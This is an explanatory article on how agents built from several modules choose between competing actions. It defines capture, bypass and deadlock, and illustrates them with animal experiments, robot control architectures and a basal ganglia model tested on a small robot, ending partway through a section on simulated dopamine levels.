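# How arbitration between competing modules fails: capture, bypass and deadlock in agents built from parts

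## What is arbitration between modules, and what counts as failure?

Arbitration between modules is how an agent built from several parts settles what to do when those parts propose different actions. Each part, or module, has its own inputs and often its own goal, and proposes actions independently. The arbiter is whatever mechanism turns the competing proposals into what the agent does. A robot with one program for avoiding walls and another for reaching its charger needs an arbiter, as does an animal or a team of language models working on one job. Researchers in animal behaviour have long studied this problem as "behaviour switching" and "decision-making", while roboticists usually call it the action selection problem.

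### One body, several demands

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, illustrate the selection problem with an imaginary animal that can only feed, drink and flee. One system tracks energy reserves and food, another tracks fluid, and a third tracks threats, all at the same time. But the animal has only one set of legs, so it cannot move towards food and away from a threat at once. They define a selection problem as one that arises whenever two or more systems seek the same limited resource simultaneously. That resource can be attention or memory as well as muscle.

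Some modules can act at the same time without conflict. Most people can walk and chew gum, for example, and competition for the leg muscles can be settled separately from competition for the jaw muscles. But compatible actions can still combine badly. Redgrave and colleagues give the example of walking forwards while looking backwards, and conclude that an agent with several independent outputs needs at least one higher level of control to decide which combinations to allow.

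A module's salience is a single number that measures the strength of its bid for control at a given moment. For feeding, this number should rise when reserves run low and when food comes into view, so it depends on both the body and the surroundings. Feeding should give way to drinking when thirst becomes more pressing, when the animal has eaten its fill, or when the search for food is getting nowhere. Even a faint sign of a predator should interrupt both. The most urgent need should not win every time, because a mammal has to groom itself at some point, although something else nearly always looks more pressing.

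The arbiter can compare bids only if they are on one scale, a common currency. A shortage of fat and an excess of salt in the blood, for example, can't be compared until something converts them to the same unit. A simple and widely used rule is then to prefer the strongest bid. Under winner-take-all, that bid gets full control and the others get none. The arbiter may be a separate part of the agent, as Redgrave and colleagues propose the basal ganglia are in vertebrates. It may also be the whole network of inhibition between modules, in which every module inhibits every other and the most active one suppresses the rest.

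### What good switching requires

An arbiter can pick the right winner and still handle the change of control badly. Suppose feeding bids 0.51 and drinking 0.49. Redgrave and colleagues want feeding to take control quickly and completely despite its small lead, which they call clean switching. They also want the losing bid to have no effect on the winner's action ("absence of distortion"). An animal that steers halfway between food and water because thirst came a close second will reach neither.

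A module also has to keep control long enough to be useful. A mouthful of berries lowers hunger a little, perhaps to 0.48, and the drinking module takes over. The animal walks off and takes a sip, and then the feeding module takes over again. This rapid switching between closely matched modules is called dithering. The usual fix is persistence, a bonus for whichever module is in control. With a bonus of 0.1, thirst must exceed hunger by more than 0.1 before the animal leaves the bush. The bonus also makes it harder for another module to interrupt when it should, such as when a hawk appears.

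Real mice are very persistent in their choices. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, kept mice short of food and water, then let them choose on each trial between a spout of liquid food and an equally close spout of water. The mice chose the same spout in long runs, with sudden and apparently random switches, rather than alternating to keep the two needs level or satisfying one completely before turning to the other. When the needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time, and that previous choice predicted the next one better than the strength of hunger and thirst did.

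### Reward, Q-values and the discount factor

In an animal, evolution and experience set the strength of the bids. In an artificial agent, these strengths often come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward, a single number it receives after each step. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, the learner aims to maximise its total reward over the long run. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might therefore learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

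Most learners count a late reward for less than an early one. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ, once for every step of waiting. The total is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the case of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. One can also read the discount factor as an assumption that everything will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, Murphy notes, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds.

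A Q-value is the learner's estimate of this discounted total for taking a given action in a given state and continuing from there. In one example, the animal is beside a bush that holds three mouthfuls, two steps from a stream, and γ is 0.9. Each mouthful gives the feeding module a reward of 1, so its Q-value for eating now is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The drinking module gets nothing during the two steps of walking and then 4 for a drink, so its Q-value for setting off now is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. An arbiter that treats Q-values as bids and takes the larger one sends the animal to the stream. If only γ changes, to 0.5, the Q-values become 1.75 for eating and 1.00 for setting off, and the animal eats.

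Choosing the action with the larger Q-value can also be a mistake. Suppose the animal will eventually both eat and drink. If it drinks first, it must then walk back to the berries and reaches them five steps late, when they are worth only 1.60, so the two modules collect 4.84 in total. If it eats first, the drink comes three steps late and is worth 2.36, for a total of 5.07. Eating first is better for the animal, although drinking had the larger Q-value, because feeding loses 1.11 by going second and drinking loses only 0.88. Humphrys, in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, points out that a learner working alone needs Q-values only to rank its own actions. In an agent with several modules, they also show how much each module would lose if it did not get its action, and so which modules can compromise with less loss.

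That arithmetic assumed that one unit of drinking reward was worth as much to the animal as one unit of feeding reward. Training the modules separately doesn't ensure this, because each module's Q-values are in the units of its own reward. Someone has to put them on a common scale before they can be compared.

### Bypass

Arbitration can fail even when the arbiter chooses well. In a bypass, for example, a module affects the world or the arbiter's inputs by a route the arbiter does not control. An effect counts as a bypass if a refusal by the arbiter would not have prevented it. The module's own bid is exempt because the design allows that input.

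Computer security has a well-developed version of this test. The reference monitor, an idea from a 1972 report for the US Air Force, is the mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access protected data. Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, lists three requirements: the system must invoke the monitor on every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If some accesses never reach the monitor, a program can bypass it. Even a monitor that checks every access will allow some it should deny if its checks are flawed. Fixing those checks would not stop a program from bypassing the monitor.

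Suppose the imaginary animal's feeding module has a private nerve to the jaw. When the arbiter gives the escape module control of the body, the legs run, but the jaw keeps snapping at every berry it passes. Or suppose activity in the feeding module damps the thirst signal before it reaches the arbiter. The arbiter then chooses feeding, which is correct given the signals it receives, but the feeding module has altered one of them. This is still a bypass, because the damping was not subject to arbitration.

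Something close to the first case happens in rats. The output of the basal ganglia normally restrains the circuits that turn the head and bite. Redgrave and colleagues describe experiments in which drugs keep that restraint lifted. Touch signals from the whiskers then seem to stay connected to the movements they trigger, and the rat appears unable to resist turning to anything that touches its whiskers and biting it if it can. Bypass can also be useful, as when a reflex pulls a paw off a thorn before any arbitration has taken place.

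### Capture and ordinary mistakes

In capture, one module gets its way more often than the agent's overall goal warrants, even though every decision passes through the arbiter. The word comes from the study of government, where critics accuse regulators of serving the industries they regulate. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that people make this accusation far too easily. They reserve the term for cases where an industry intentionally acts to turn regulation "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that regulation shifted away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes money,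 so anyone looking for winners is almost certain to find some.

A module can win often without having captured the arbiter. Winner-take-all arbitration always produces a winner, and a starving animal that feeds all day has a good arbiter. A test for capture therefore needs a standard independent of the contest. We can compare the actual arbiter with a reference arbiter that receives bids as accurate as the animal's senses allow and always chooses what best serves the animal as a whole. The actual arbiter is captured if, over many decisions, a module wins clearly more often than it would under the reference arbiter and no bypass explains the difference.

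Counting errors cannot show whether arbitration has failed, because a competent arbiter also makes them. Suppose a rustle in the grass means a predator one time in twenty, being caught is a loss of 100, and running away loses 2 in feeding. Staying put loses 5 on average, so the animal should run at every rustle, even though nineteen flights in twenty will be needless. The escape module has not captured the arbiter, because the reference arbiter would run as well. If the animal walks to a pool that dried up overnight, that is an ordinary mistake, because the reference arbiter would have sent it there on the same evidence. Random misjudgements that favour feeding one day and drinking the next are also ordinary mistakes, because over time they give no module a surplus.

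Capture occurs, for example, when an animal's hunger gauge sticks at "empty". The feeding module bids high, the arbiter compares the bids correctly, and the animal keeps eating even though it is full and growing thirsty. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) did nearly this to male mice that had eaten freely, using light to switch on AgRP neurons, which help produce hunger. In earlier experiments, recounted in *From Reductionism Toward Integration*, such stimulation made well-fed animals eat as if starved. Each male then had twenty minutes with food and a receptive female. The males spent the least time mating when they were well fed and stimulated, less even than after 48 hours without food. With no food in the cage, they mated about as much in every condition, so the stimulation had not simply suppressed mating.

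A mouse that has gone 48 hours without food also neglects the female in favour of eating, but it needs the food. The stimulated mouse is a case of capture only because it did not need the food. The capture was partial, since the female's presence reduced the mice's eating in every condition, including stimulation. Carpenter and Moss similarly distinguish degrees of capture in regulation. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation or a complete replacement would, while weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them.

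Their requirement of intent should not be part of the definition for modules. A stuck gauge has no intent, and neither does the drinking module beside the bush. Yet if the animal met the same layout every morning, an arbiter that always took the larger Q-value would favour drinking each time, to the animal's detriment, and would count as captured even though no bid was false. Writing about modules often uses the language of motive. *Action selection methods using reinforcement learning* (Humphrys, 1997) describes "competition between selfish" parts of a mind, and those parts are pieces of a program. "Competing" means only that the modules make demands the agent cannot meet together. Some modules may turn out to have something like aims, which would affect how they come to capture an arbiter, but the test for capture does not depend on whether they do.

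### Deadlock

An agent is in deadlock when it makes no progress on any goal, although each module could make progress if it acted alone. We can test for this by giving each module sole control of the body in turn, in the same situation and for the same length of time, and seeing whether it makes progress. In a drought with no food or water in reach, no module would, so the animal is not in deadlock. Nor is an animal in deadlock when it crouches motionless while a hawk circles, because staying still helps it avoid being eaten. An animal that moves constantly can be in deadlock if it always turns back before it reaches food or water.

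Suppose the animal is equally hungry and thirsty, stands midway between the bush and the stream, and has an arbiter that gives a module control of the body only when its bid leads by a clear margin. Neither bid does, and if both needs grow at the same rate, neither ever will, so the animal starves within sight of food that the feeding module alone would have reached in a few steps. Richman and colleagues trace the puzzle to Aristotle, who put a hungry and thirsty person in this position. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In Richman and colleagues' own experiment, mice kept choosing between the two spouts even when both were equally close.

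Deadlock can occur without a tie between modules. In Redgrave and colleagues' account of the basal ganglia, every movement stays restrained until the selector releases the winner. If the selector fails to release any movement, the animal falls into akinesia, a state in which it barely moves and only an especially strong stimulus will rouse it. This can happen even when the systems that issue the commands are working.

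## How do robots decide which module acts?

Robot builders have tried many kinds of arbiter, from a ranking built into the wiring to a vote on every steering angle. The designs differ most in how much each module sends, which ranges from a single command or number to a score for every action the robot could take.

### Fixed priority

A typical robot of the early 1980s processed information in a series of stages, from sensing through mapping and planning to movement, and every stage had to work before the robot could move. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) instead proposed a stack of layers, known as the subsumption architecture. The bottom layer keeps the robot from hitting things and can run it alone. The next makes it wander, and the third picks a distant spot and steers the robot toward it. Brooks built and debugged the bottom layer first, then added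 the others without changing it.

The modules in these layers send short messages over fixed wires. A higher layer can suppress a lower module's usual input through a wire connected to that input, replacing it with its own message for a set time. It can also inhibit a lower module, which blocks that module's output. The lower layer keeps computing commands, and they take effect again when the messages from above stop. The designer fixes the priorities in the wiring in advance, so no part of the robot compares the layers' messages to choose between them.

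The method worked on a real robot. With only the bottom layer running, the robot found an empty space and stayed there until something came near, so two people could herd it through doorways. With all three layers running, it headed for the far end of the room, went around people who stepped in its way and still reached its goal. If a higher layer produced no result in time, the lower ones kept behaving sensibly.

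Fixed priority is prone to capture, because a higher layer overrides the lower ones whenever it sends a message, even on weak evidence. Brooks knew that priorities depend on circumstances, and gave the example of a robot that is inspecting railway track when a train approaches. A fixed ranking can handle this if the top layer sends messages only when it detects a train. But if the detector gets stuck reporting a train, the robot will stay beside the track until the fault clears, because no lower layer can make it resume the inspection.

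Redgrave and colleagues point out that the ranking also gets harder to choose as robots gain behaviours. Five modules can be ranked in 120 ways, and ten in about 3.6 million. Often no ranking is right. Kaminka notes in *Command and Behavior Fusion*, a set of lecture slides, that a goal-seeking layer placed above an obstacle-avoiding one must itself avoid obstacles, since it overrides the layer that would have done so. In Brooks's earlier robot, a module in the second layer did this by taking the bottom layer's reading of nearby obstacles and working out its own way round them.

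### Mutual inhibition and the central switch

A network of mutual inhibition needs no ranking of modules. Each module sends an excitatory signal to the shared output, such as the wheels, and an inhibitory signal to every other module. If one module is slightly more active than another, it inhibits the other more than the other inhibits it. The less active module weakens and inhibits the first one less, so the first becomes even more active, until it alone controls the wheels.

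Capture is possible here too, because a module with unusually strong inhibitory links can suppress others whose needs are greater. Two evenly matched modules can also suppress each other until a random fluctuation favors one of them.

The main objection to mutual inhibition is the amount of wiring. Each of n modules needs a link to each of the n − 1 others, for a total of n(n − 1) links. With a central switch, each module needs one link to send its salience and one to receive permission, for a total of 2n. Both designs need six links for three modules, but five modules need 20 links under mutual inhibition and 10 with a switch, and fifty need 2,450 and 100. Adding a fifty-first module takes 100 more links under mutual inhibition and two more with a switch.

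Redgrave and colleagues use this argument to explain why evolution might favour a central selector, since neural activity consumes energy. Links between programs use almost no resources, but someone still has to set the strength of all 2,450. A separate switch also makes a robot easier to modify, because when selection emerges from the whole network, a change meant to improve one movement can alter which module acts.

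A central switch is a single point of failure. If it stops working, all fifty modules lose control of the wheels although each could still drive them, which is deadlock. If one module fails in the inhibitory network, the other forty-nine still compete. But a module stuck at full activity can suppress all the others, just as it would win every contest at a switch, so removing the centre does not protect against capture. A module with its own line to a motor can also bypass a central switch, although a designer can look for such a line more easily when every legitimate route passes through one place.

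### Spreading activation

Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, also let selection emerge from activation and inhibition among modules, but added some ability to plan. Each module has a list of the conditions it needs and the results it produces, which determine its links to other modules. The project notes *Maes Nets* describe a cycle in which the user sets the goals, the environment sets the facts, and activation spreads through the network until one module has enough to fire. Its action changes the facts, and activation keeps spreading.

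Suppose a hungry animal is some distance from a berry bush. The goal of being fed activates the eating module, which can't run until the animal is at the bush. The eating module therefore passes activation back to the walking module, which can get the animal there. The animal starts walking, although walking satisfies no need in itself.

A module that prepares for several goals can collect activation from all of them. Searching might then capture the network, beating eating even when there is food in front of the animal. Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, reports a related weakness in Maes's design, which does not favour actions that satisfy a need over actions that only lead up to satisfying it. The design did very badly in a simulated world where an animal had to survive and breed. One of Bryson's programs only pursued mates and lived less than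 half a day on average, but it still outscored the best available version of Maes's network.

### Voting on every heading

When a module sends only its preferred command, the arbiter has no information about which other commands the module would accept. Kaminka gives an example in which an obstacle-avoiding module accepts any heading from 20 to 160 degrees and rates 90 highest, while a goal-seeking module accepts −30 to 30 and rates 0 highest. Winner-take-all picks either 90 or 0, and the other module can accept neither. The average, 45, takes the robot too far from its goal. Any heading from 20 to 30 would be acceptable to both modules.

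Command fusion combines the modules' proposals into one action. If the modules score every option, it can find a heading that suits more than one of them. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, describes an arbiter that does this by voting, "without the need to average commands". DAMN stands for Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, and the system drove Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles. Each steering module gives every possible turn a vote between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplies each vote by its module's weight, adds up the results for each turn and picks the turn with the highest total.

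Suppose a tree stands straight ahead of a vehicle, and one module proposes steering 20 degrees to the left while another proposes 20 degrees to the right. Averaging the two proposals would steer the vehicle into the tree. If the modules instead vote on each direction, the first might give +1 to left, −1 to straight ahead and +0.2 to right, and the second might give +0.3, −1 and +0.9. The totals are 1.3, −2 and 1.1, so the vehicle passes on the left.

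Voting avoids the tree only if the votes reflect the danger. Suppose each module scores headings by how close they are to its favourite: 1 for the favourite, 0.6 for straight ahead and 0 for the far side. Left and right then total 1 each and straight ahead totals 1.2, so the vehicle hits the tree. DAMN's goal-seeking module voted in a similar way, spreading its votes in a bell curve around the turn it preferred. Two equal bell curves add up to a single peak in the middle whenever their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, which for headings 40 degrees apart means a standard deviation of 20 degrees or more. The vehicle needs another module to vote against going straight ahead. Here a weighted vote of −0.3 would be enough, but it would leave left and right tied. DAMN also had a module that voted against reversing the current turn, a form of persistence that helped stop the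 steering from swinging back and forth.

The weight given to each module matters as much as how the module votes. Kaminka works through an example with four headings, first with equal weights and then with weights that depend on the situation. When an obstacle is near, votes for avoidance count double and votes for goal-seeking count half. When none is near, the weights reverse.

| Heading | Avoidance | Goal-seeking | Total, equal weights | Total, obstacle near | Total, no obstacle near |
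|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | −20 | +25 | +5 | −27.5 | **+40** |
| 20° | −10 | +5 | −5 | −17.5 | +5 |
| 30° | +30 | +10 | **+40** | +65 | +35 |
| 160° | +60 | −30 | +30 | **+105** | −30 |

With equal weights, the robot takes 30 degrees, which is neither module's first choice. With either of the other settings, the module with the larger weight gets its first choice. The rule that sets the weights is therefore a higher-level arbiter, and a module that could influence it could capture the vote. A module could also capture the vote by using a larger scale than the others. DAMN prevents this by limiting votes to between −1 and +1, while the scheme in Kaminka's slides allows votes of any size.

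### When one module has to win

Some conflicts have no good compromise. Kaminka gives the example of a robot that should go fast to reach a distant goal but stop for an obstacle close ahead. At a speed in between, it may still hit the obstacle. DAMN handled speed separately for this reason: each speed module output a maximum allowed speed, and the arbiter chose the lowest. Any module could therefore limit the vehicle's speed, so a faulty one that always output zero could keep the vehicle still.

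The vehicle's speed must also suit its steering. If one module controls the steering and another controls the speed, the vehicle may take a sharp turn at a speed meant for a straight road. DAMN reduced this risk by sending the chosen turn to many of its speed modules before they voted.

Scheutz and Andronache, in *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*, use two cases on a grid to show why neither selection (making one module's move) nor fusion (combining the moves) is always better. In the first, an agent can reach its target by moving left and then down, but an obstacle blocks the diagonal, so combining the two moves fails. In the second, both straight moves are blocked and the diagonal is open, so only combining them works. They built agents that switch between selection and fusion, and these did better than agents with a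 fixed rule on a variety of simulated and robotic tasks, although the mechanism that decides when to switch can still be wrong.

### Potential fields

Potential fields are a simpler form of command fusion. Each module sends a single imaginary force, with a direction and a strength. These forces pull the robot toward the goal and push it away from obstacles, and it moves in the direction of their sum. No component chooses between the modules, and a module cannot indicate a second-best direction.

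Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, tested the method on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. They switched off its sonar and entered the obstacles into its map by hand, so that sensor noise could not explain what happened. They identified four faults that they considered inherent in the method:

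- The robot can get trapped in a dead end, such as the inside of a U-shaped obstacle.
- It may refuse to pass between two obstacles that are close together, such as the posts of a door.
- It can begin to swing from side to side when it travels beside an obstacle.
- It swings more severely in a narrow corridor, where both walls push on it.

The doorway is a clear case of deadlock. The goal-seeking force alone would take the robot through the gap, but the pushes from the two posts add up to a force pointing straight back.

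The swinging comes from delay. By the time the robot has turned away from a wall, it is further off than the command assumed, and it overshoots. For a robot moving almost parallel to a wall, Koren and Borenstein derived the stability condition

N × V × (τ + T) < 1

where V is the speed, τ the lag of the steering motor, T the time between sensor readings, and N the amount by which the commanded direction changes for each metre the robot moves towards or away from the wall. In the corridor tests V was 0.8 metres per second, τ was 0.3 seconds and T was 0.065. With those figures, the robot beside a single wall stays stable only while N is below about 3.4 radians per metre. At half the speed the limit doubles, which is why slow robots and simulations had hidden the problem. In a wide corridor, CARMEL adjusted smoothly when one wall jutted out. In a narrow one, the same disturbance set it swinging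 until it crashed. Koren and Borenstein then gave up potential fields altogether.

Brooks's robot had a related problem, because its second layer also added forces. If faulty sonar readings led it to choose a goal behind a wall, the goal's pull and the wall's push nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped. Another module, which monitored whether the robot was idle, then started a search for a new destination. Kaminka describes other ways to free a robot, including a random push, though this makes it unsteady, and a force that repels it from places it has already visited.

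### The case for structure

By the 1990s many researchers thought that a robot in a changing world should keep all its modules active and avoid committing to one course of action. Bryson tested this view in a simulator built by Toby Tyrrell, in which a small animal has to eat, drink, avoid predators, keep clean, sleep in its den and find mates, and is scored by how many times it mates. Tyrrell's best design, an extension of an early command-fusion network, kept every module running and chose only at the level of final actions, so it could find actions that served several needs.

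Bryson's design, Edmund, chooses an action in stages. It goes down a ranked list of drives, such as fleeing and mating, and selects the first whose trigger is present. It then goes down a ranked list of steps for that drive alone. This brings back the fixed ranking and the risk that the top items keep control indefinitely. Edmund limits this risk by preventing some drives from taking control again too soon. After the animal has looked round for predators, for instance, that drive is blocked for at least five cycles so that lower drives can run.

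| World | Edmund | Parallel design | Edmund, scarce food | Parallel design, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund mated more often in three of the four worlds, and by a wider margin when food was scarce. It did worse in the third variant, where activities such as running and mating used much less energy, even after Bryson revised it for that world. Bryson also knew the score to beat and ran thousands of trials to tune six of Edmund's thresholds. The results do not prove that a ranked structure makes better choices in general.

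The stronger evidence is about design effort. Edmund had 26 thresholds, all but six set to one of four standard values, while the parallel design had 264 weights, 75 of which were neither 1 nor −1. Bryson wrote Edmund's program in about six days. When the animal misbehaved, Bryson could often find the responsible rule and change it, as when the animal kept freezing in front of cats that then killed it. Some faults had no such fix. The animal often perceived predators that weren't there. Giving these alarms a high priority disrupted mating, while a low priority got the animal killed sooner.

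Bryson acknowledges in *Action Selection, Control State and Reactive, Behavior-Based AI* (1996) that an agent attending to one activity is slower to react to everything else. But Bryson's later survey, *Cross Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, found that agents need an explicit way of ordering their actions to be both reactive and capable of complex tasks.

### What survives in current robots

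Ranked lists like Edmund's are now common in the form of behaviour trees, which game developers first used to control characters. A program runs through the tree many times a second, and each branch returns success, failure or "still running". A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running, so their priority is fixed. A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. Designers can rearrange whole branches without rewriting the modules inside them, but an early branch that never fails or finishes will keep all later branches from running.

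Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation system for robots, has a behaviour tree at the top. If the robot gets stuck, the tree can have it clear its obstacle map, turn on the spot, wait or back up, much as Brooks's idle-watching module started a new search. DAMN is no longer an active project, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*, but one of Nav2's controllers, below the tree, uses a similar kind of voting. It generates many short paths, scores each on factors such as closeness to obstacles and progress along the route, and adds up the weighted scores. It also rejects any path that would cause a collision, whatever its total.

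Several robots announced in 2025 place a slow planner above a fast motor policy, a neural network trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model breaks a job into steps and passes each step in words to a second model that moves the robot. In Figure's Helix, a system for humanoid robots, a vision-language model updates its output seven to nine times a second, and a motor policy issues 200 commands a second.

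The planner in such a robot coordinates movements but does not approve each one. Helix's motor policy issues between 22 and 29 commands for every update from the planner. If one of those commands knocks over a glass, the planner may be too late to stop it, which makes this a bypass unless a faster safety override can step in. The policy may also have no separate modules for reaching and for avoiding obstacles. It learned both together, so the engineer has no bids to inspect and no weights to adjust when one behavior wins too often.

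## Does the brain have a central selector?

Redgrave and colleagues propose that the central switch in vertebrates is the basal ganglia, a group of linked clusters of neurons deep in the brain. They think the basal ganglia settle conflicts between systems that lie far apart. Much selection probably takes place elsewhere, between neighbouring neurons that inhibit each other.

Every group of vertebrates seems to have a version of the main parts of the basal ganglia. The largest input region, the striatum, takes up roughly the same share of the forebrain in all of them, while the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, has grown enormously in mammals. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the switch did not need to grow in proportion to the number of systems competing for control. They also cite studies showing that rodents without a cortex still eat, groom, mate and defend themselves. Damage to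 the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts the same behaviours. So the cortex is not needed to organise these basic activities, although it may still make other choices.

### How the circuit releases one action

Each system that can start a movement sends its command directly to the motor centres, and a branch of the same pathway carries a copy to the basal ganglia. Dudman and Krakauer describe this arrangement in the motor cortex, where neurons that project to the brainstem and spinal cord also send many branches into the striatum. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the pattern of firing in a group of neurons could specify the action, while total firing could give its salience and serve as a common currency for comparing actions.

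The output neurons of the basal ganglia constantly inhibit the motor centres, so the commands do not normally get through. These neurons fire about 30 times a second in rodents and 60 in primates, according to Humphries's *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output* (2025). Many of them are in a region called the substantia nigra pars reticulata (SNr).

A strong bid activates neurons in the striatum, which inhibit the output neurons for that one action. Once those output neurons fall silent, the command already present at the motor centre takes effect. Weak bids have little influence because neurons in the striatum stay inactive until a lot of input arrives at once.

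Another input region, the subthalamic nucleus, receives the same bids and excites the output neurons for every action. This strengthens the restraint on all actions, so the striatum must directly inhibit an action's output neurons strongly enough to release it. Redgrave and colleagues think the excitation also arrives slightly before the inhibition, so it briefly interrupts the current action and makes it easier for a new one to take over.

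### The 2001 model

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned this circuit into a set of equations in 2001. Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) restate them in *A robot model of the basal ganglia* and divide the circuit into two pathways. In the selection pathway, one group of striatal neurons inhibits the output for its own action, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the outputs for all actions. In the control pathway, a second group of striatal neurons and the same subthalamic nucleus act on the external globus pallidus, which inhibits both the subthalamic nucleus and the output. When more modules compete, subthalamic excitation rises, but inhibition from the pallidus also rises and limits it. Without this control, many weak bids could together generate enough excitation to block every action.

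The output for action i is

output(i) = 0.9 × S − D(i) − 0.3 × P(i) + 0.2

where S is the activity of the subthalamic nucleus summed over all actions, D(i) is the direct inhibition from the striatum, P(i) is the inhibition from the pallidus, and 0.2 is a constant that keeps the neurons firing at rest. Negative results count as zero. With no bids at all, the output is 0.169. An action is completely blocked when its output is at or above that level, completely released when its output is zero, and partly released in between.

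Dopamine, a chemical signal that reaches the striatum from the midbrain, changes how easily the circuit releases an action. The model represents the steady background level of dopamine as a number, λ. The model multiplies the input to the first group of striatal neurons by 1 + λ and the input to the second by 1 − λ, and both changes make release easier.

Suppose the imaginary animal has five possible actions, and only feeding and drinking have bids. The equations then give these results:

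| Feeding bid | Drinking bid | λ | Feeding released | Drinking released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 51% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 87% | 30% |

A pure winner-take-all rule would choose feeding in every row. In the model, the same two bids can produce no movement, a hesitant version of the right movement or two movements at once, depending on dopamine. Raising both bids by the same amount also lets the losing bid interfere.

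The table leaves out a feedback loop that Humphries and Gurney added in 2002, so it shows the direction of these effects but not their size in the full model. When the model releases an action, the loop lets signals return through the thalamus, a relay station, to the cortex, where they strengthen that action's bid, so the model tends to persist with it.

According to *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction*, basal ganglia units of this general type can carry out a statistical test that is optimal for choosing between several options on noisy evidence. The circuit would therefore make a good selector, but this doesn't establish that it is one, because many circuits could do jobs they didn't evolve to do.

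### A robot with a model selector

Prescott and colleagues tested whether the model could control a robot. They based the task on the behaviour of hungry rats, which in an unfamiliar arena first keep to the walls and later carry food from the centre to a corner. The robot was 6 centimetres wide and had a gripper. Its arena was 55 centimetres square. Small cylinders served as food, and lights marked two "nest" corners.

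The robot had five modules, one each for looking for a wall, following a wall, looking for a cylinder, picking one up and putting it down in a nest. Each module computed its salience as a weighted sum of what the robot sensed and two internal drives: "fear", which fell with time in the arena, and "hunger", which rose until the robot delivered a cylinder. The robot multiplied each module's command by how far the model had released that module, then added the results, so a losing module that was not fully blocked would distort the winner's movement.

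In five 300-second trials, the model fully released one module and blocked all the others on 84.4 per cent of time steps. It released modules only partly on 9.7 per cent and released none on 5.9 per cent. The robot followed walls at first, then collected cylinders and took them to the nest. On about one time step in ten, the module in control stayed in control through persistence, even though a competing module had higher salience.

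That persistence was not enough for picking up a cylinder. The robot had to back away to make room for its arm, and its short-range sensors then lost the cylinder. This lowered the bid for picking it up and raised the bid for searching. Prescott and colleagues therefore gave the pick-up module a "busy signal", a boost that it added to its own bid until the robot had raised its arm again. If the busy signal never switched off, the module could capture the robot.

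They then added 0.4 to every bid on every time step. The ranking of the bids stayed the same, but the robot did not deliver a cylinder in any of the five 120-second trials. It moved slowly and tentatively as it left the wall. Once it found a cylinder, it repeatedly approached, began to pick it up, then went back to searching.

The cause was in the feedback loop. When the sensors lost the cylinder, the model briefly released searching as well as picking up. The double release weakened the feedback that the pick-up module's internal clock depended on. The clock reset, the busy signal stopped and the model selected searching. The robot then found the same cylinder and began again. This is dithering, but between two steps of one task that served the same drive.

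Prescott and colleagues set the salience weights by hand and adjusted them while watching the robot. The first experiment therefore shows that the circuit can select well when someone has scaled the bids properly, and the second shows how much its performance depends on that scaling.

### Too little and too much dopamine

A later study of the same robot, *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024), varied λ and kept the rest of the design. It ran five 120-second trials at each of 18 levels between 0.03 and 0.46, then 26 more at the levels with mixed results. To succeed, the robot had to find and follow a wall, then deliver a cylinder to a nest.

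All 30 trials with λ between 0.20 and 0.28 succeeded. Every trial at 0.12 or below failed, as did every trial at 0.46, and most levels in between gave some successes and some failures.

At low levels, the model only partly released even the winning module, so the robot slowed down. At a level of 0.03, the robot stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial when its drives should have made it move, compared with 2 seconds at intermediate levels. At 0.12, it failed to raise its arm after the pick-up movement in 80 per cent of trials, because the module lost control too early. The robot then sensed its own lowered arm as an obstacle and circled slowly until the trial ended.

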